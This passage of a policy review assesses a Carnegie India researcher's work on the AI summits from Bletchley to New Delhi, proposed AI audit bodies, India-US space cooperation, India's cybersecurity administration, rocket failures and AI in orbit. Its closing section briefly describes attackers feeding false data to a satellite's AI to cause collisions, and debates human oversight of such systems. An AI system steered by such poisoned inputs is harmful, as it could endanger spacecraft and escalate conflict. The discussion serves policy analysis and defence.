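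Bharadwaj calls this a broadening from earlier concerns about bias and freedom of speech, and he credits India with extending the summits' agenda to security. But the Bletchley Declaration had already expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The institutes may have kept that part of their work and given less attention to the rest.

The essay also treats two meanings of "security" as one. The renamed institutes look for ways people could use AI to cause serious harm, while the New Delhi text mostly concerns AI systems that are secure, robust and trustworthy. A hospital's diagnostic tool is secure in the New Delhi sense if it resists hackers and works reliably, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is a security problem in the British sense however reliable it is. The British institute's work thus remains closer to the Bletchley summit's concerns than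 its new name suggests.

Companies' promises changed more clearly. At Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required them to set limits for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it within those limits. At New Delhi, thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to improve testing across languages and cultures, especially underrepresented ones.

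*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called the New Delhi promises "fairly mild" on frontier risks. It noted that the declaration did not mention frontier AI, even though company leaders at the summit predicted human-level AI within years. But it acknowledged that the stricter Seoul promises had achieved little, as several signatories had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised.

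Bharadwaj sees the proposed AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying AI in developing countries, as evidence of India's continuing interest in safety. The working group on safe and trusted AI was using that name in December 2025, when CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026* listed a roundtable on it, but the declaration calls it the Trusted AI Commons. According to *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, the proposal covers evaluation tools, benchmarks and methods for deliberately probing a system's weaknesses. All of this is safety work, so the example supports Bharadwaj's view of India and shows that the absence of the word "safety" proves little about whether a project addresses it.

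Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who chaired the working group, makes a fuller defence in Singh and Ravindran's *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), a Carnegie India podcast. He argues that it would have been wrong to open a summit in the Global South with existential risk, when AI could improve basic health care and schooling there. In his view, trust requires safety, but also that people can see a system is safe. He estimates that more than 60 percent of the summit's events dealt with safety and related matters.

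The argument about priorities is reasonable, but the estimate isn't very informative because Ravindran's category includes access to AI and cross-border collaboration, which could cover most of what happens at any AI summit.

Later in the same interview, he acknowledges that models able to find and exploit software flaws on their own had come as a surprise in the months since the summit. He says India would have to use foreign models to defend its software because its developers had concentrated on other applications. That weakens the case for leaving frontier risks out of the declaration, because a country that runs clinics and public services on software is exposed to such models whether or not it builds them.

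Carnegie India also took part in the summit it was assessing. It was a knowledge partner to the working group on economic growth and social good, as a footnote elsewhere in the collection discloses, and contributed to that group's library of successful AI projects. In October 2025 it co-organised an official preparatory event, described in Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* (2025). The working group it supported was separate from the one on safety, but these roles still gave the centre an interest in the summit's reputation.

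### What the endorsements show

Bharadwaj regards the wide support for the New Delhi Declaration as a sign that India succeeded in balancing different approaches to AI. All the G7 countries signed, including the United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. China and Russia signed too. Support grew after the summit closed, from 88 countries and organisations on 21 February to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

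The British signature is the best test of his reading. By his account, the United Kingdom stayed out of the Paris statement because the text was unclear on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The New Delhi text barely addresses either subject, yet the United Kingdom signed it. The government therefore probably had other reasons, such as maintaining good relations with India or the fact that signing required little of it.

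Signing the declaration required very little of the signatories. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in six places the signatories only "take note" of an initiative. The United States could sign even though it stated at the same summit that it rejected global governance of AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

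Support also fell when the content became more specific. The separate Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to computing power and other resources, received 25 endorsements from countries and organisations, and 22 countries supported the safety group's guidance note on AI governance. The note only lists the issues a national policy should address, and Ravindran believes almost none of the 22 would have backed a prescriptive version.

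The declaration's content is weak, but it has some value because it kept the United States, China and Russia in the same process. Bharadwaj had accepted a similar compromise on autonomous weapons, with weaker obligations in return for wider participation. But Bletchley had brought in the United States and China with a voluntary text that named the dangers plainly. Nigeria and South Africa, which had both endorsed the Paris statement, are also missing from the Indian ministry's list for New Delhi.

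### Norms and an audit body for Switzerland

The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027, and Bharadwaj has two suggestions for the Swiss hosts. He thinks the leading AI countries have little interest in a global watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, so he does not propose one.

He would first like Switzerland to use its neutrality and its experience with international organisations to lead talks on what "secure" and "trustworthy" AI should mean. States would then develop norms and the means to comply with them. This would fill a gap, since the New Delhi text uses such words without specifying what a developer must do to meet them. However, Ravindran's experience with the guidance note suggests that support may shrink once the definitions impose requirements.

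The other suggestion is a body modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. It would independently audit AI models, including for how well they work in particular local settings. Testing is expensive and, Bharadwaj observes, often restricted to large technology companies and state-backed institutes. A shared body would let developing countries and startups use the tools and take part in safety work.

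In 2024 he wanted India to gain such expertise through a national institute. In the 2026 essay he looks for a way to provide it to countries that cannot afford one. He does not discuss India's institute, though its record would help readers judge whether national bodies are enough.

He also does not say who would pay. The Trusted AI Commons is a discouraging example, because it did not attract enough money to develop its own tools and will begin as a repository for other people's work. An audit laboratory would need specialist staff and a lot of computing power every year. Companies might contribute, as they already do to MLCommons, an organisation that maintains shared tests. But an auditor that depended on money from the companies it examined would find it hard to prove its independence.

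Access would be an even greater problem. CERN's physicists use accelerators that the laboratory owns, while AI auditors would examine other people's models. They could download those with openly released weights and test many commercial ones through public interfaces. To inspect a model before its release, or to find out how a company trained it, they would need the company's consent or a law that compels the company to cooperate. The EU's AI Office has legal powers within the EU market, but a body in Geneva would have only the powers that states agreed to give it.

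The most capable models come from the United States and China, and Ravindran expects governments to negotiate over access to them. The audit body would therefore need cooperation from an American administration that had just rejected global governance of AI. The administration may find Bharadwaj's version easier to accept than an inspectorate, since auditors could publish findings but not punish anyone. Companies have also shown some interest. At New Delhi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would go further than Bharadwaj's proposal.

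A smaller version could start with the languages and local settings that the thirteen companies promised to test more thoroughly. That work requires native speakers and good test questions more than trade secrets. A health ministry could use the results to check whether a chatbot gives safe advice in its patients' languages before paying for it.

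## Space partnership, cybersecurity and AI in orbit

Between his two pieces on AI safety institutes, Bharadwaj returned to space policy and began writing about cybersecurity. Most of this work concerns India's programmes and ministries, and he wrote the articles alone.

### The TRUST initiative and the NISAR satellite

In February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi and US President Donald Trump announced TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology), an initiative that promotes joint work by governments, companies and universities in fields such as AI, semiconductors, biotechnology, energy and space. It replaced a similar initiative that the two countries' national security advisers launched in January 2023, under President Biden.

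*100 Days of TRUST and Trump* (Chaudhuri, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) made recommendations for the initiative, drawing on discussions at the Global Technology Summit that April. In the first chapter, Chaudhuri reported that technology had been one of the easier subjects to negotiate. But much depended on a trade agreement and changes to India's nuclear liability law, which insiders expected to "ultimately shade all else".

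Bharadwaj's chapter, "In Space We TRUST", covers civil space cooperation. He identifies the main obstacle as the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting military and related technology. Many Indian space startups have expanded to the United States since India opened the sector to private companies in 2020, but they struggle to exchange information with their American branches because of ITAR. Bharadwaj wanted the Indian and American governments to use a trade dialogue they had set up in 2023 to ease these restrictions for companies under the same holding company.

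This is his most practical recommendation because he names the rule and the officials who could change it. But common ownership does not remove the American concern, since the information still leaves the country. The chapter does not suggest which kinds of information the United States could safely release or what safeguards companies should offer in return.

His other recommendations cover four areas:

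- **Human spaceflight:** a joint docking mission, and a plan for India's space agency, ISRO, to take part in Gateway, NASA's proposed station near the Moon.
- **Astronaut safety:** a working group of the two agencies and a common safety standard for joint missions.
- **Planetary protection:** a joint laboratory on keeping spacecraft from carrying life from Earth to other worlds or bringing contamination back.
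- **Earth observation:** competitions for companies to find uses for satellite data, and access for Indian firms to a NASA programme that buys data from small satellites.

The chapter does not rank these ideas or estimate their costs. A working group needs little more than willing officials, while a docking mission would need years of funding from both governments.

In *Securing Space*, a podcast published on 30 April 2025, Bharadwaj and Victoria Samson discussed anti-satellite weapons, cyber threats and how India and the United States could work together on them (Bharadwaj and Samson, 2025). Samson works on space security at the Secure World Foundation, an American organisation that promotes the sustainable use of space.

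The trade dispute escalated on 30 July 2025, when the United States announced 25 percent tariffs on Indian goods. On the same day, an Indian rocket launched NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA and ISRO had developed together over eleven years. NASA built one of its two radars and ISRO the other. The radars can detect slight changes in the Earth's surface through cloud and at night, and the satellite covers land and ice twice every twelve days. The data are public and should help predict and manage natural disasters.

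Bharadwaj (2025), in *NISAR Soars While India-U.S. Tariff Tensions Simmer*, argued that NISAR had stayed insulated from politics and offered a "playbook" for joint work on AI infrastructure, quantum research, semiconductors and medicines. But by his own account, American worries about military uses of India's space programme largely stopped cooperation from the 1960s until the late 1990s. In 1992, American opposition to a deal for rocket engines delayed the GSLV, the rocket that later launched NISAR, by four years.

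NISAR was also ready to fly when the tariffs were imposed, so its launch shows that a nearly finished project can survive a dispute. It is weaker evidence of whether the two governments would start a new one. A semiconductor plant would be harder still, because its owners would compete for sales and keep their designs secret, while NISAR's partners had agreed to give their data away.

### Who is responsible for India's cybersecurity

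Bharadwaj's *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025* (1 September 2025) examines a change to the Allocation of Business Rules, which divide the Indian government's work among its ministries. The rules had not given cybersecurity to any single ministry, which led to disputes over who controlled it. The home ministry, for example, reportedly tried to take over CERT-In, the national team that responds to computer security incidents, from the electronics and IT ministry.

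An amendment in September 2024 divided the work more clearly by giving the National Security Council Secretariat "overall coordination and strategic direction for cybersecurity" and assigning particular subjects to three ministries. Some important bodies still get their duties from other laws or decisions.

| Area | Main body | Part of government | Assigned in the 2024 amendment? |
|---|---|---|---|
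| Overall coordination | National Security Council Secretariat | Prime Minister's Office | Yes |
| Cybersecurity and incident response | CERT-In | Electronics and IT ministry | Yes, to the ministry |
| Cyber crime | Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre | Home ministry | Yes, to the ministry |
| Telecom networks | Department of Telecommunications | Communications ministry | Yes |
| Critical systems, such as power and banking | National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre | An intelligence agency under the Prime Minister's Office | No |
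| Military networks | Defence Cyber Agency | Defence ministry | No |
| International talks | Cyber Diplomacy Division | External affairs ministry | No |

Bharadwaj describes the result as a "hub and spoke" model, in which the secretariat coordinates ministries that carry out most of the work. He finds that their duties still overlap. CERT-In, the centre for critical systems and the telecom department all look for threats to the same networks. The Defence Cyber Agency and the intelligence agency that runs the centre for critical systems both conduct cyber operations, with no clear division of work between them.

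His best example is an attack on an essential telecom network. It would concern the telecom department, CERT-In, the home ministry and the centre for critical systems, but the amendment does not specify how they should work together. By his account, the telecom company might also have to notify both CERT-In and the telecom department within six hours. The states would be involved too, because India's constitution makes them responsible for policing.

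In 2023, a parliamentary committee recommended a central authority for cybersecurity. Bharadwaj is wary of this because separate agencies can act quickly in their own sectors without waiting for instructions. He would rather government, business and universities share responsibility, with clearer rules on coordination. That is sensible, but someone still has to take charge when agencies disagree during an attack. He acknowledges that it is unclear whether the secretariat can give orders or only coordinate.

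The article is a useful guide to who does what, but it offers little evidence of how well the system works. It mentions the ransomware attacks of 2022 and 2023 on the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, a major public hospital, but doesn't describe how the agencies responded. Bharadwaj also writes that data breaches cost India $2.18 million in 2023. That figure is far too low for a whole country and is probably the average cost of a single breach.

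He ends by comparing India's approach to the saying "If it works, don't touch it." The gaps he describes make that hard to accept. When he wrote, India had also not yet published a national cybersecurity strategy drafted by a task force formed in 2019.

The article mentions calls to protect satellites as critical infrastructure, and Bharadwaj returned to the subject in a podcast that October. In *Cybersecurity in Outer Space*, Bharadwaj and Blount (2025) discussed how hard it is to establish legally who is behind a cyberattack on a satellite. P. J. Blount, a space lawyer at Durham University, stressed that countries must protect ground systems as well as spacecraft.

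### Two failures of India's main rocket

The Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV) has launched many of India's spacecraft since the 1990s, including its first missions to the Moon and Mars. One PSLV failed during its third stage in May 2025, and the next did too on 12 January 2026. These were the rocket's first consecutive failures. The second flight was carrying an imaging satellite for the military, and South First (2026) reported that 15 smaller satellites were lost with it.

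In *The PSLV Setback*, published on 30 January 2026, Bharadwaj identified four problems. First, India has no ready substitute for the PSLV, and replacing the government satellites lost on the two flights could take two or three years. Second, the failures could make launches more expensive for Indian startups. Third, none of the Indian companies on the January flight had insured their satellites, because they could not find affordable cover. Fourth, the rocket has carried more than 400 foreign satellites, so its reliability affects India's diplomacy.

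Bharadwaj puts the cost of launching on the PSLV at about $8,500 per kilogram, against $2,720 to $3,720 for SpaceX's Falcon 9. He argues that small customers may still prefer the PSLV because SpaceX requires a minimum order of 50 kilograms. On his figures, that minimum would cost $136,000 to $186,000, so the PSLV would be cheaper only for satellites below roughly 16 to 22 kilograms. This estimate is rough because prices per kilogram usually assume a full rocket, and small customers tend to pay more.

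He considers failure a normal part of spaceflight and notes that the PSLV has succeeded in 59 of 64 missions. But that record is less reassuring when two consecutive rockets have failed in the same stage. Before the second launch, ISRO had reportedly followed the recommendations of the committee that investigated the first failure, and it held more readiness reviews than for any earlier PSLV, so either the committee missed the cause or the corrections did not work.

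Bharadwaj proposed that the armed forces and the defence research agency develop their own rockets for small, urgent payloads. He also wanted private companies to take over more PSLV production so that ISRO could work on new rockets and missions. Since ISRO had withheld the report on the first failure, he called on it to publish at least a detailed summary of any new investigation. He also urged the government to issue an updated launch schedule.

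Others wanted to move faster. ThePrint's opinion piece *PSLV is obstructing ISRO’s transition to a new era* urged the government not to delay the handover to industry. Linganna, an analyst quoted by The Week (2026), suggested it might be time to retire the design.

Publishing the findings is the most urgent of Bharadwaj's remedies because the others partly depend on it. A private manufacturer would inherit any flaw in the design, and customers and insurers cannot judge the risk without knowing what went wrong.

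Since then, a private rocket has become an alternative to one built by the military. The Indian company Skyroot successfully launched its Vikram-1 on 18 July 2026. CAPSS (2026), a New Delhi think tank on air power, argued that the air force and the Defence Space Agency should use this private capability. Buying launches could be quicker than developing another rocket, but Vikram-1 is much smaller than the PSLV and could replace it only for lighter satellites.

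### AI in orbit

Bharadwaj combined his interests in space law and AI in an interview with Almudena Azcárate Ortega, a space lawyer at the Secure World Foundation. Carnegie India released the full conversation as a podcast on 7 May 2026 and an edited version on 15 July. The views on AI in the interview, *AI in Outer Space* (Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega, 2026), are mostly hers because he asked the questions.

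One important use of AI is to keep satellites from hitting debris or each other. Bharadwaj observed that the number of possible collisions is becoming overwhelming for human operators. Azcárate Ortega explained that developers are building AI systems to predict collision risk and find the most efficient way to avoid a collision. On-board systems can also schedule a spacecraft's work without constant human input.

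He asked whether AI was encouraging aggressive behaviour in orbit, such as "dogfighting" between satellites. She rejected the term because satellites usually move slowly and predictably, and some manoeuvres take days. In her view, such dramatic language can itself raise tensions.

She was more concerned about the "black box" problem. People can see an AI system's inputs and outputs but often cannot tell how it reached a decision. Military activity in space is already secretive. If an AI system moved a satellite towards a rival's spacecraft, the satellite's owner might be unable to explain why, and the rival might assume hostile intent.

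An attacker could also feed the AI false data to send a satellite into the path of debris or into another satellite, turning an ordinary spacecraft into a weapon. Azcárate Ortega knew of no documented case. In the full podcast, *Space Security in the Age of AI* (Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega, 2026), she called the scenario speculative to a degree but said states recognised the danger.

The law makes it hard to settle who should pay for such a collision. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. The state is liable for damage to another country's satellite in orbit only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. Azcárate Ortega pointed out that many organisations may help run one satellite, and that another may operate its AI.

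The claim would still be against the launching state, so the victim would not need to sue the software company. Proving fault would be harder. The victim might have to show that the operator used an untested system or ignored a warning, which would require records of the data the AI received and the commands it gave. If a hacker caused the collision, the dispute could depend on whether the operator's poor security counted as fault. The convention does not define the standard of care, and states have no settled practice for AI.

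Azcárate Ortega therefore wants people to supervise AI when its actions could cause a conflict or a dispute over liability. A human "in the loop" takes part in every step of a decision, for example by approving each manoeuvre. A human "on the loop" supervises less closely, perhaps watching the system and stepping in when something looks wrong. In the edited interview, she asks for a human at least "on the loop", but in the podcast she added that a tense situation would "probably" need one in the loop.

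Bharadwaj describes operators as overwhelmed. AI would save them much less time if a person had to approve every manoeuvre. Operators could let AI handle routine debris and require human approval before a satellite approaches another country's spacecraft, but they would first need to agree on which cases are routine.

He also asked whether governments should make rules for AI in space before an accident or wait until one happens, and whether those rules should be a new treaty or voluntary guidelines. Azcárate Ortega thought the Outer Space Treaty still provided the right principles, much as a constitution does, and that states could pursue binding and voluntary rules together. Bharadwaj took a similar position on autonomous weapons.

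He was more doubtful about the political will, noting that the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, had produced no new instruments on space in recent years. She was encouraged that the UN had moved from expert groups of up to 25 states to working groups open to every member. These space groups are separate from the GGE on autonomous weapons. Wider participation gives smaller countries a voice, but it does not resolve his doubt about political will. She also said that 193 states find it much harder to agree than the two superpowers that led the talks on the Outer Space Treaty.

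His most distinctive suggestion was that national AI institutes could test models used in space and share the results. He thought, but wasn't certain, that they had already done something similar. Azcárate Ortega did not take up the idea. Such tests could give operators evidence that a system was safe and help courts or governments decide whether using it was careless. But states might refuse to share results from military satellites, where the risk of escalation is greatest.

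The July interview appears to be Bharadwaj's latest publication. It was the only piece by him on a copy of Carnegie India's home page that lists events up to August 2026. The page also featured a new article by Charukeshi Bhatt, his co-author on autonomous weapons, on whether a UN treaty would come too late. According to Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026), the tenth edition of the conference he helps convene was scheduled for 2 to 4 December in New Delhi.
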